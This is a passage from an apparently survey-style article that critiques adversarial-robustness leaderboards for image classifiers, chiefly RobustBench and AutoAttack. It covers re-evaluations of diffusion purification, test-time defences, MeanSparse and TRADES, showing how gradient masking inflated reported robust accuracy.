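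The ranking of the models depends heavily on the measure used. MultiRobustBench includes two networks from Rebuffi and colleagues, whose l-infinity network led RobustBench in 2021. The one trained with the l2 norm ranks second on average, and the one trained with the l-infinity norm ranks seventh, although it is the best of all 16 models against the hardest warping attack. The three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth on average.

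Dai and colleagues face a problem that any leaderboard with several threat models will share, which is how to combine the scores. An average describes an attacker who picks a method at random, which was one of Carlini's objections to DEEPSEC. The worst case describes a sensible attacker, but every model scores close to zero on it. The top three worst-case scores are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, which are too low and too close together to justify preferring one model over another.

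Dai and colleagues' attacks may also be less thorough than RobustBench's. To save time, they used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the three norms, and left out Square Attack, the one that most often exposes gradient masking. A model by Jin and Rinard has the third-best worst-case score, but it may be ranked too high, since AutoAttack had already broken another of their models.

In both benchmarks, l2 training transferred better than l-infinity training, although the two used different datasets and largely different attacks. Neither re-scored a whole RobustBench table, so they show that ranks can change a lot when the attack changes, but not how often this happens.

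### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to spot?

Another objection is that AutoAttack's images would not get past even a simple filter. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, broke each image down into coarse and fine repeating patterns with a Fourier transform. They then trained a standard classifier to tell altered images from clean ones by the strength of these patterns. The table shows how often AutoAttack fooled the image classifier, and how often it did so without being noticed by the detector:

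| Radius | CIFAR-10: fooled | CIFAR-10: fooled and undetected | ImageNet: fooled | ImageNet: fooled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 100% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 43.6% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 5.8% | 96.9% | 40.7% |

In a follow-up paper, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) concluded that RobustBench's attack is unrealistically strong and may hold back defences that would be useful in practice.

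These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the classifiers had no adversarial training and much smaller changes would have fooled them. On ImageNet, an attacker who cut the radius from 8/255 to 1/255 would still fool the classifier almost every time and would escape detection in more than 40% of cases. This would not work against a robust model, because small changes no longer fool it on most images. The 2021 paper leaves open whether the detector can be combined with adversarial training.

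The attacker also did not know that a detector existed, although the 2019 guidelines require that the attacker know the defence. This requirement matters in practice because The Odds are Odd, another detector, failed once Tramèr's group designed an attack specifically for it.

False alarms also matter, because a detector could catch every attack by rejecting every image. The 2021 paper reports F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered images, the scores imply that the ImageNet detector rejected about 45% of clean images at 4/255. A second version, which also used the classifier's internal values, rejected about 10%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the false-alarm rate was under 4%.

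The effect is not limited to AutoAttack. In the 2022 study, the detector that looked only at the image also caught every CIFAR-10 image altered by FGSM or PGD. It missed 53% of those from DeepFool and 43% of those from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, both of which look for the smallest change that fools the model. The detector seems to respond to attacks that use up the whole radius. Robust accuracy depends on whether any change within the radius fools the model, so an attack can still measure it correctly while making needlessly visible changes.

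### Necessary but not sufficient

Croce and colleagues cite the criticism and accept that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is not enough, but they argue that it is necessary. An attacker who may rotate, recolour or redraw an image can usually also make a change of 8/255, so a model that fails against an attacker limited to such changes also fails against the freer one. If a model's robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 is at most 73.71%, it is also at most 73.71% against an attacker who can make those changes and others.

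The argument holds as long as the images within the ball keep their labels, which most do. But it supports only the scores, not the ranking of the models. If one model scores 70% within the ball and another 65%, they could score 10% and 40% against a less restricted attacker without either exceeding its limit. Results from Kang's and Dai's groups suggest that such reversals happen.

The second part of the reply is that a ball is well defined. A program can quickly check whether a change is allowed, and a certificate needs an exact statement of what it covers. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which studies attacks without a norm, concedes that their strength is hard to compare fairly and that a provable defence against them has no clear definition. Gilmer and colleagues also say the precise rules made follow-up research easier.

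They asked researchers either to study attackers that exist or to give a reason other than security for studying small norms. Croce and colleagues offer such reasons, citing work in which networks with l2 or l-infinity robustness were easier to interpret or were better starting points for learning a new task. A leaderboard can be useful for that kind of research even if no attacker stays within its radius. A company choosing a model to resist fraud has much less reason to trust its ranking.

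The more recent *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, of which adversarial robustness is only one. The others include clean accuracy, robustness to corruptions and unfamiliar kinds of images, how well confidence matches accuracy, and the number of parameters. The adversarial robustness score combines accuracy under FGSM and PGD and divides it by clean accuracy. Adversarial training improved that score and robustness to unfamiliar images, but lowered clean accuracy and made results less even across classes. Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities into one score and let users set the weights, so the best model depends on what the user needs it for.

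## Do the admission rules keep out real robustness?

RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random choices or an optimisation loop, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. If some of these models are more robust than the listed ones, the top-ranked model is not the state of the art. Several groups have since attacked excluded defences individually, carefully enough to estimate the robustness of each.

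### Nine test-time defences

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. Each defence adds this procedure to an ordinary classifier, the base model. The base model also works alone, so the study could measure what the procedure adds. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, except that Chen's defence was tested at 2/255. Its claimed figure comes from a rebuilt copy tested with the original attack.

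| Defence | What it does to each input | Claimed | Re-measured | Base model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Passes it through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen | Corrects the network's internal values | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu | Alters the image to lower the model's confidence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra | Alters the image to raise the model's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
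| Shi | Alters the image until two views of it give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian | Alters the image in one learned step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang | Alters the image until a detector rates it as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | Alters the image to restore its natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

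All nine robustness claims were too high. Four defences scored below their base models, although three of those gaps are two points or less and could be noise. The four that scored above their base models started from classifiers with little or no robustness, and only Yoon's gained much. Its 33.7% is real robustness, but Mądry's adversarially trained network from 2017 scores 44.04% under AutoAttack without extra computation at inference.

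Alfarra's defence could not have worked. It adjusts the image to make the model more confident in the class the base model already predicts. The predicted class stays the same, so any image that fools the base model also fools the defended one. The extra confidence only flattens the loss that most attacks rely on. RayS, which uses only the predicted class, reduced the accuracy of both models to 66.6%.

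Some claims were inflated partly because developers misused AutoAttack. They ran it on the base model and passed the resulting images to the full defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so with a robust base model most of the images passed on were unchanged. Mao's defence had 67.0% robust accuracy under this method, 63.9% when the strongest failed attempts were passed on instead of the originals, and 58.4% when the whole defence was attacked directly.

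Croce and Hein worked on both this study and RobustBench, so they had a stake in the result. But Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, independently measured Yoon's defence at 33.5%, almost the same figure. They also measured Kang's defence at 49.28%, below the 53.69% of its base model. The leaderboard lists a larger network of Kang's type at 64.20%, so the rules did not even keep out all nine methods.

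### Adding noise and removing it again

Yoon's defence is an early form of diffusion purification, the approach with the highest claims among the excluded defences. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure first mixes the input $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

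$$\hat x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 brightness levels, while an attacker limited to 8/255 has moved each value by at most 8. The diffusion model removes the noise in dozens of small steps of length $h$:

$$\hat x(t-h)=\hat x(t)+\tfrac{h}{2}\,\beta(t)\big[\hat x(t)+2\,s_\theta(\hat x(t),t)\big]+\sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\;\xi$$

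Here $s_\theta$ is a neural network's estimate of the direction in which the image becomes more probable, β sets the noise level at time $t$, and ξ is fresh noise added at each step. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The method's main attraction is that neither network needs training on adversarial examples. Its developers concede that purification is too slow for real-time use.

Purification has to add enough noise to disrupt the attack without erasing the picture. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is highest with a moderate amount of noise, and attributes the weakness of short purification partly to its gradients being easier for attackers to compute. Some of the apparent benefit of longer purification may therefore come from gradients that are harder to compute.

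### Why the first tests overrated DiffPure

As with Defense-GAN, a PGD attack on DiffPure needs gradients through every step of the process, and storing all the steps takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards in time and stores almost nothing. The method is exact in theory, but its actual accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that AutoAttack with these gradients left DiffPure with 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

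Lee and Kim got around the memory limit by computing gradients through a shortened diffusion process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then used these gradients to attack the full defence. Under PGD, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the new ones. AutoAttack was a much weaker attack than PGD even with the new gradients, leaving robust accuracy at 63.60%. Lee and Kim therefore recommend testing this kind of defence with PGD, averaging each gradient over many random draws.

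They also tried the approximation that had broken PixelDefend, which computes the gradient as if purification did nothing, but DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to diffusion models changing even clean images considerably. The approximation is close for blurring or JPEG compression, which leave a clean image nearly unchanged. Many developers had relied on this approximation as their strongest test. A purifier called GDMP fell from 75.59% to 24.06% once Lee and Kim attacked it with better gradients, and DISCO, which uses no diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero.

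Later groups computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else when needed. Using this method, *ADBM* (2024) reports 41% to 46% for DiffPure, depending on the sampler and the number of steps.

Checkpointing code can also be wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in every earlier implementation it examined. In some, rounding made the backward pass run the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. The most serious fault affected MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which the software switches off by default. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing derivatives restored, it scored 25.78%, even when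 the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each image.

### Ten tries at the same image

The robust accuracy of a randomised model depends on how many times the attacker may submit the same image. If $f_r$ is the classifier with random draw $r$, and the attacker has $M$ tries with the same altered image, the score is:

$$\text{score}(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\Big(\Pr_r\big[f_r(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]\Big)^{M}$$

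Suppose a model classifies each attacked image correctly on 90% of its random draws. If the attacker gets one try per image, the model scores 90%. With ten tries, the attacker fails every time with probability $0.9^{10}$, so the score is 35%. If the model answered by majority vote over 11 draws, each answer would be correct 99.97% of the time, and the score after ten tries would be 99.7%.

A different model might always be right on nine images in ten and always wrong on the tenth. It would also score 90% after one try, but it would still score 90% after ten tries. Two models can therefore tie under one definition and be 55 points apart under another.

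Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, measured the effect on DiffPure. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 90.98% over ten draws, but the model classified only 76.56% of images correctly on all ten. If every image had been equally likely to be misclassified, the second figure would have been about 39%, so DiffPure is reliable on most images and erratic on a minority. Under attack, the model classified 46.3% of images correctly on some draws and incorrectly on others. Wang and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate of the ten-try score requires at least ten draws per image, whereas most earlier tests used one.

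DiffHammer addresses a problem with averaging gradients over a model's random draws. If half of the draws are fooled by brightening a pixel and the other half by darkening it, the average gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. DiffHammer looks for the largest group of draws that the same change can fool, and targets it. It reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% under PGD.

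Kassis and colleagues dispute that this selection is necessary. Using their corrected gradients, they compared DiffHammer with a plain attack and found a difference of three images out of 256 on DiffPure, when the classifier took a majority vote over ten draws. On GDMP the plain attack was clearly better. The main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 are:

| Test | Attack | Condition for a correct answer | Robust accuracy |
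|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, shortened process | One draw | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened process | One draw | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | Average over ten draws | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | All ten draws correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten draws | 39.45% |
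| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | All ten draws correct | 17.19% |

The re-tests used 256 or 512 images and different classifiers, so gaps of a few points mean little. The two lowest figures are low mainly because the attacker gets ten tries. Ten is a reasonable number for a login system that locks after ten failures, but too few for a spam filter, which a spammer can test without limit. The figures for a single draw or a majority vote, which lie between about 39% and 47%, are the ones to compare with deterministic models.

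Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy much further, to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 draws. But their attack makes smooth changes to whole regions of the image under a limit on perceptual distance, not an l-infinity radius, so the result doesn't affect DiffPure's place in an l-infinity table. The attack was equally effective when the classifier behind the purifier was adversarially trained. *TARO* (2026) proposes a newer purification method and reports that it withstands this attack much better than standard purifiers. That result comes from the method's own developers, and similar claims by the developers of earlier methods have mostly not held up.

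### Real robustness, but not enough to compete

DiffPure, a diffusion purification defense, raises a classifier with almost no robustness to about the level of Mądry's 2017 network, with better clean accuracy. But its robust accuracy is still more than 25 points below the 73.71% of RobustBench's leader.

Purification might still have been valuable as an addition to a robust classifier. Wang and colleagues tested this with two adversarially trained networks and three purifiers. The figures show the average over ten draws under the most effective of their four attacks:

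| Classifier | Without purification | With DiffPure | With GDMP | With likelihood maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.0% | 51.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 49.3% | 51.6% | 53.1% |

None of the six combinations beat the classifier alone. This matches the result for test-time defences, where the extra procedure helped only if the base model had little robustness.

Removing the randomness to comply with the rules would not help DiffPure either. A version with a fixed random seed would be deterministic, but the seed would be part of the published model, so attackers would know the random draws in advance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes attacks with this knowledge, under which the defence had little ability to remove perturbations. This suggests that the defence works mostly by keeping attackers from finding a good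 direction for the perturbation.

### When randomness comes with a proof

The ban on randomness is harder to justify for randomised smoothing, whose standard form comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, where $p$ is above one half, no l2 change smaller than $R$ can alter the result:

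$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In the proof, changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only by a limited amount, whatever the classifier does.

With σ = 0.25, or 64 brightness levels, a 97.7% vote gives $R = 0.5$, the radius used in RobustBench's l2 table. The evaluator can't compute the vote share exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If all the copies agree, about 300 are enough to certify this radius with at most a 0.1% chance of error. If some disagree, the evaluator needs more, and certificates typically use thousands of copies per image.

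This approach works poorly for the l-infinity table. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 size of 1.74. To certify that distance with the same noise, the evaluator would need about four trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way. Doubling the noise to 127 brightness levels reduces the number to about 27,000, but it also obscures most of the picture.

The exact vote share is fixed by the image and the classifier. Only the estimate is random, so randomness is not a source of protection here, unlike in DiffPure. An attacker gains almost nothing by resubmitting an image, and the guarantee holds even against attacks not yet invented.

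RobustBench nevertheless has no place for such a model. Even when certified models obey the rules, Croce and colleagues rank them by their accuracy under attack, like any other entry. RobustBench's FAQ refers readers interested in verified methods to other papers. Putting certified accuracy and accuracy under attack in one column would be misleading. If a smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 60% and another model scores 65% under AutoAttack, the first is at least 60% robust and the second at most 65%, so either could be more robust. A separate table of certified accuracy would avoid this problem without leaving smoothed models out.

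Kassis and colleagues raise the more practical objection that certificates cover only small l2 changes and take too much computation. But RobustBench's l2 table also covers only small changes, and a table can include the amount of computation needed for inference.

### A network of oscillators

Some recent defences use non-standard networks and don't purify the input. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) replaces ordinary units with oscillators, which are arrows of length one that can rotate in $N$ dimensions. At every step, each oscillator turns partly towards its neighbours and partly towards a signal from the image. If an attack disturbs a few oscillators, the others are meant to pull them back. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on labelled images in the usual way, with no adversarial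 examples.

The oscillators start in random positions, so RobustBench would not accept the main version. Habibi and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack's version for randomised models, averaging each gradient over 20 draws, and report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is almost three points above RobustBench's leader, with less than 1% of the leader's training computation.

Their other results show that the figure is too high. When they ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested the oscillator network on the resulting images, its accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attack made without access to the defended model thus lowered accuracy more than one that used its weights, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. The drop is also suspiciously large. When Mądry's group attacked their robust network with images made on an ordinarily trained copy, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points,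 compared with 16 for the oscillator network.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the score further. The score would fall to about 60% if the two attacks fooled entirely different images and an image counted as robust only when both failed. They also cite Square Attack as evidence against masking, because it left a score of 81.81% and so fooled fewer images than the gradient attacks. That result rules out one sign of masking, but the transfer attack shows another.

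The results are also erratic. Increasing $N$ from 2 to 4 raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Two training runs with the same listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that arrows confined to two dimensions have too little freedom to follow an attack. Alternatively, the gradients may be less useful to an attacker when $N$ is 2.

The randomised version of AutoAttack is therefore not a fair test of this defence on its own, because it contains only two attacks, both based on gradients. A variant of the defence with a fixed starting position allows a better test. It scored 76.81% under the same two attacks and appears to satisfy all three admission rules. The full AutoAttack would add targeted attacks and Square Attack, and an attacker could also use transferred images and gradients averaged over a neighbourhood, the method that broke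 k-winners-take-all.

### What it would take to lift each rule

The rule against optimisation loops has the strongest support, since none of the nine test-time defences improved a robust base model. The memory problem that motivated the rule is largely solved, because checkpointing can produce exact gradients through long computations. A standard test could combine three attacks image by image: a direct attack with checkpointed gradients, images transferred from the base model (including failed attempts), and a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. It should also report the base model's score to show what the loop adds. Croce, Gowal and colleagues recommend similar steps, but they found that the best attack varied by defence. Someone would therefore first have to show that a fixed combination matches hand-built attacks on defences it was not designed for.

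The rule against randomness is justified for defences like DiffPure and the oscillator network, but it is too broad. RobustBench could admit smoothed classifiers now, in a separate table ranked by certified accuracy. For other randomised defences, it would have to fix the number of tries or require a majority vote of a set size, then use at least that many draws per image. The attack would need both many draws per gradient and transferred images, because the current randomised version of AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of DiffPure and the oscillator network.

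These re-evaluations provide little new evidence about the rule against zero gradients, since none of the defences relied mainly on a flat output. The case for the rule still rests on older failures such as thermometer encoding. To lift the rule, RobustBench would need a program that automatically finds a smooth substitute for any flat step. The search tool by Yao and colleagues does only part of this.

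## Have defences been fitted to the standard attack or the test set?

Anyone can download AutoAttack and the CIFAR-10 test images, so a developer can run RobustBench's whole evaluation hundreds of times before submitting a model. This could inflate a score in two ways. The model may resist AutoAttack's four methods but not other attacks within the same radius. Or the developer may have tried many versions and kept one that happens to do well on these 10,000 images.

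A defence that only resists AutoAttack will lose much of its accuracy under a different attack on the same images. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses this as a general test, on the grounds that a robust model should not lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger. A model fitted only to the test images will stay accurate under new attacks on them, but will lose more accuracy than comparable models when the same attack is run on new photographs.

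Croce and colleagues expected some developers to adapt their defences to AutoAttack, and they invite outsiders to submit attacks partly to prevent this. The results of those attacks, and of others that never reached the leaderboard, show how far AutoAttack's scores can be trusted.

### Stronger attacks on ordinary robust networks

RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table lists 98 defended models, and for 16 of them it records a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack found. For eleven of the 16, the models' developers had added MultiTargeted to their own evaluation. This attack is a form of PGD that restarts several times and targets a different wrong class each time. It lowered the 2021 leader's score by only two images, and the largest of the eleven reductions was 13 images, or 0.13 points. In the CIFAR-100 table, RobustBench attributes reductions of 0.01 and 0.06 points on two models to another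 attack, MALT.

MultiTargeted closely resembles the targeted attack that AutoAttack already contains, so it may miss the same weaknesses. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, looked for a weakness that ordinary gradient attacks overlook. Many attacks try to raise the margin loss, which is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=z_{\max}-z_y$$

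The gradient of this loss is the sum of two directions, one that raises the wrong class's score and one that lowers the correct class's score. If they conflict and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one and may fail to find an adversarial example.

Suppose an attacker can move an input anywhere from −2 to +2, starting at 0, and the two classes have these logits:

| Position | Correct class | Wrong class |
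|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| +2 | 3 | 2 |

Near 0, a small step to the right lowers the correct class's score twice as much as the wrong class's. The margin loss therefore sends the attack to the right, where it ends at +2 without changing the predicted class. An attack that only maximised the wrong class's score would go left and succeed. The usual checks for obfuscated gradients miss this problem because the gradient is neither missing nor random.

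Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack starts each run on only one of the margin loss's two terms, alternating between them from one restart to the next, and then switches to the full loss. On 6 of 17 defences, it lowered robust accuracy by more than two points compared with the best existing single attack.

That comparison was with single attacks, though, and AutoAttack combines four attacks. Ma and colleagues found strongly imbalanced gradients in four networks that RobustBench also lists, but AutoAttack had already shown that all four were weak. On RobustBench, these networks score between 29.35% and 36.64% and rank between 88th and 93rd.

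Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, provide a direct comparison with AutoAttack on highly ranked models. They kept the two-stage procedure but replaced the logits in the margin loss with probabilities:

$$L_{\text{PM}}=p_{\max}-p_y$$

The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of two others:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{PM}}=p_y\,\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}}+p_{\max}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{CE,target}}$$

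The first part lowers the correct class's score in favour of any wrong class, and the second raises the score of the strongest wrong class. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the weights are 0.867 and 0.117, so the attack mostly favours any wrong class. When the top two classes are almost tied, the weights are almost equal and the attack focuses more on the strongest wrong class.

Xie and colleagues tested this probability margin attack on 29 of the highest-ranked l-infinity models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Alone, it came close to AutoAttack's results in about 3% of the time. Together with a targeted version of APGD, it beat AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. For the ten CIFAR-10 models they also combined 17 attacks image by image. The table shows five of the ten, with robust accuracy in percent:

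| Network | AutoAttack | Margin decomposition | Probability margin | 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.10 | 71.14 | 71.10 | 71.00 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 93.25% clean accuracy | 70.70 | 70.74 | 70.67 | 70.56 |
| Mixed classifier | 68.06 | 68.59 | 68.43 | 67.07 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 92.16% clean accuracy | 67.75 | 67.79 | 67.72 | 67.57 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 88.74% clean accuracy | 66.14 | 66.68 | 66.24 | 66.04 |

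Margin decomposition alone was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on all ten models. Together, the 17 attacks lowered nine of the scores by 0.07 to 0.18 points, or about 11 images on average, without changing the order of those nine models. The remaining model, the mixed classifier, lost 0.99 points and fell from third place to fifth.

These corrections are small for adversarially trained networks. But all 17 attacks use gradients, so their agreement does little to rule out that a model misleads gradient attacks in general. AutoAttack's Square Attack strengthens the evidence because it uses no gradients and would probably have exposed crude gradient masking.

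One entry in the CIFAR-10 table, the small five-layer network, has a certificate, so its robustness can be checked without relying on any attack. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and the certificate proves at least 32.24%, so AutoAttack cannot have overestimated it by more than 0.40 points. However, this network was trained to be easy to certify, and no such proof exists for the large networks at the top of the table.

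### MeanSparse and other additions to robust networks

AutoAttack made much larger errors on a few models that developers built by adding something to a robust network. The most prominent example uses MeanSparse, a method from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, names a MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, which is its score under AutoAttack. RobustBench also records a stronger attack that reduces the score to 73.10%, and ranks the network second.

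MeanSparse changes a network after training, by adding a step next to its activation functions. The step compares each internal value $a$, called a feature, with that feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ on the training images. If the value is close to the mean, MeanSparse replaces it with the mean:

$$\tilde a=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\[2pt] a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

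The constant α sets the width of the band. Small deviations from the mean become zero, and large ones stay as they are. The developers argue that the small deviations contribute little to correct classification but that attackers can exploit them.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2.0 and the band extends 0.1 to either side. A clean image gives the feature a value of 2.04, which MeanSparse changes to 2.0. If an attacker pushes the value down to 1.95, the output is still 2.0, so the perturbation has no effect at this point in the network, as intended.

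The same step can also mask gradients. Inside the band the output is flat, so the gradient for that feature is zero. Pushing the value from 2.04 to 2.12 takes it out of the band and makes the output jump from 2.0 to 2.12, but the zero gradient gives a gradient attack no signal to do this. The network still satisfies RobustBench's rule about non-zero gradients, because features outside the band pass their gradients on as usual.

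An attacker can restore the missing signal with backward pass differentiable approximation, for example by computing the gradient as if the MeanSparse step let every value through unchanged. RobustBench reports results for both versions of APGD with this approximation on three MeanSparse networks, two for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100:

| Original network | Original network under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under the adapted attack |
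|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Under the adapted attack, all three networks with MeanSparse scored below the originals. The AutoAttack gains are therefore no longer evidence that MeanSparse improves these three networks. It may not make networks less robust either, since every figure is an upper bound and a better attack might lower the originals too. On ImageNet, the developers reported an increase from 59.56% to 59.64%, or only four images out of 5,000.

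RobustBench does not mark the MeanSparse entries as potentially unreliable, so Square Attack evidently did not lower their scores enough to trigger the automatic warning.

Bunzel's mistake shows how an outdated score can spread even when the leaderboard has the correction. His ten most robust CIFAR-10 models also include a network with a neural ODE block, in fifth place by AutoAttack score. RobustBench ranks it 16th because a stronger test reduced its robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. The mistake hardly affects his main finding, which concerns clean accuracy. His ten models average 93.65%, and the ten that rank highest by best known robust accuracy average 93.52%.

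The neural ODE network shows the same pattern as MeanSparse. It adds a new block to the network that led RobustBench in 2021, whose best known robust accuracy is 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, the block seemed to add almost five points. But in a stronger test that also used adversarial images made on the original network, the new network scored more than two points below the original. The block had made adversarial examples harder for AutoAttack to find, but many of those made on the original network still worked.

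Mixed classifiers, which combine a robust network with a more accurate but fragile one, show smaller errors. For MixedNUTS, the developers' own stronger test lowered robust accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71%. The mixed classifier that Xie and colleagues tested was unusually sensitive to the attack's loss function. Under ordinary PGD, it classified 74.96% of images correctly with the cross-entropy loss but 69.52% with the margin loss. That gap is more than five points, compared with about two or less for the other nine CIFAR-10 models. RobustBench still lists the mixed classifier eighth, at 68.06%, but the 67.07% that Xie and colleagues found would put it tenth.

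Apart from the k-winners-take-all network, every CIFAR-10 entry with a recorded gap of more than 0.13 points either adds a component to a robust network or mixes a robust network with another network. None of this shows that developers tuned their models to AutoAttack on purpose. A developer who tries several additions and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score will tend to select masking by accident, because masking raises that score as real robustness does.

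The table may also contain errors that nobody has found. It lists no result lower than AutoAttack's for 82 of the 98 models, which could mean that stronger attacks failed or that nobody tried them.

### When adversarial training itself masks gradients

Adversarial training usually produces networks that gradient attacks can measure well, but not always. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found exceptions in one of the most widely used methods. TRADES, which won the 2018 competition, trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for clean and attacked versions of the same image:

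$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and β sets how much this difference counts. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of them gave these results:

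| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who relied on PGD would choose the unstable network, which looks better on both clean and attacked images. Under AutoAttack, however, that network is only about half as robust as the other. Square Attack was much more effective against it than any of the gradient attacks, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

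Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With β at 3, 7 of 10 runs were unstable with training batches of 256 images, all 10 with batches of 128, and none with batches of 512. Raising β to 6 almost eliminated the instability, while lowering it to 1 made every run unstable at all the batch sizes and learning rates they tried.

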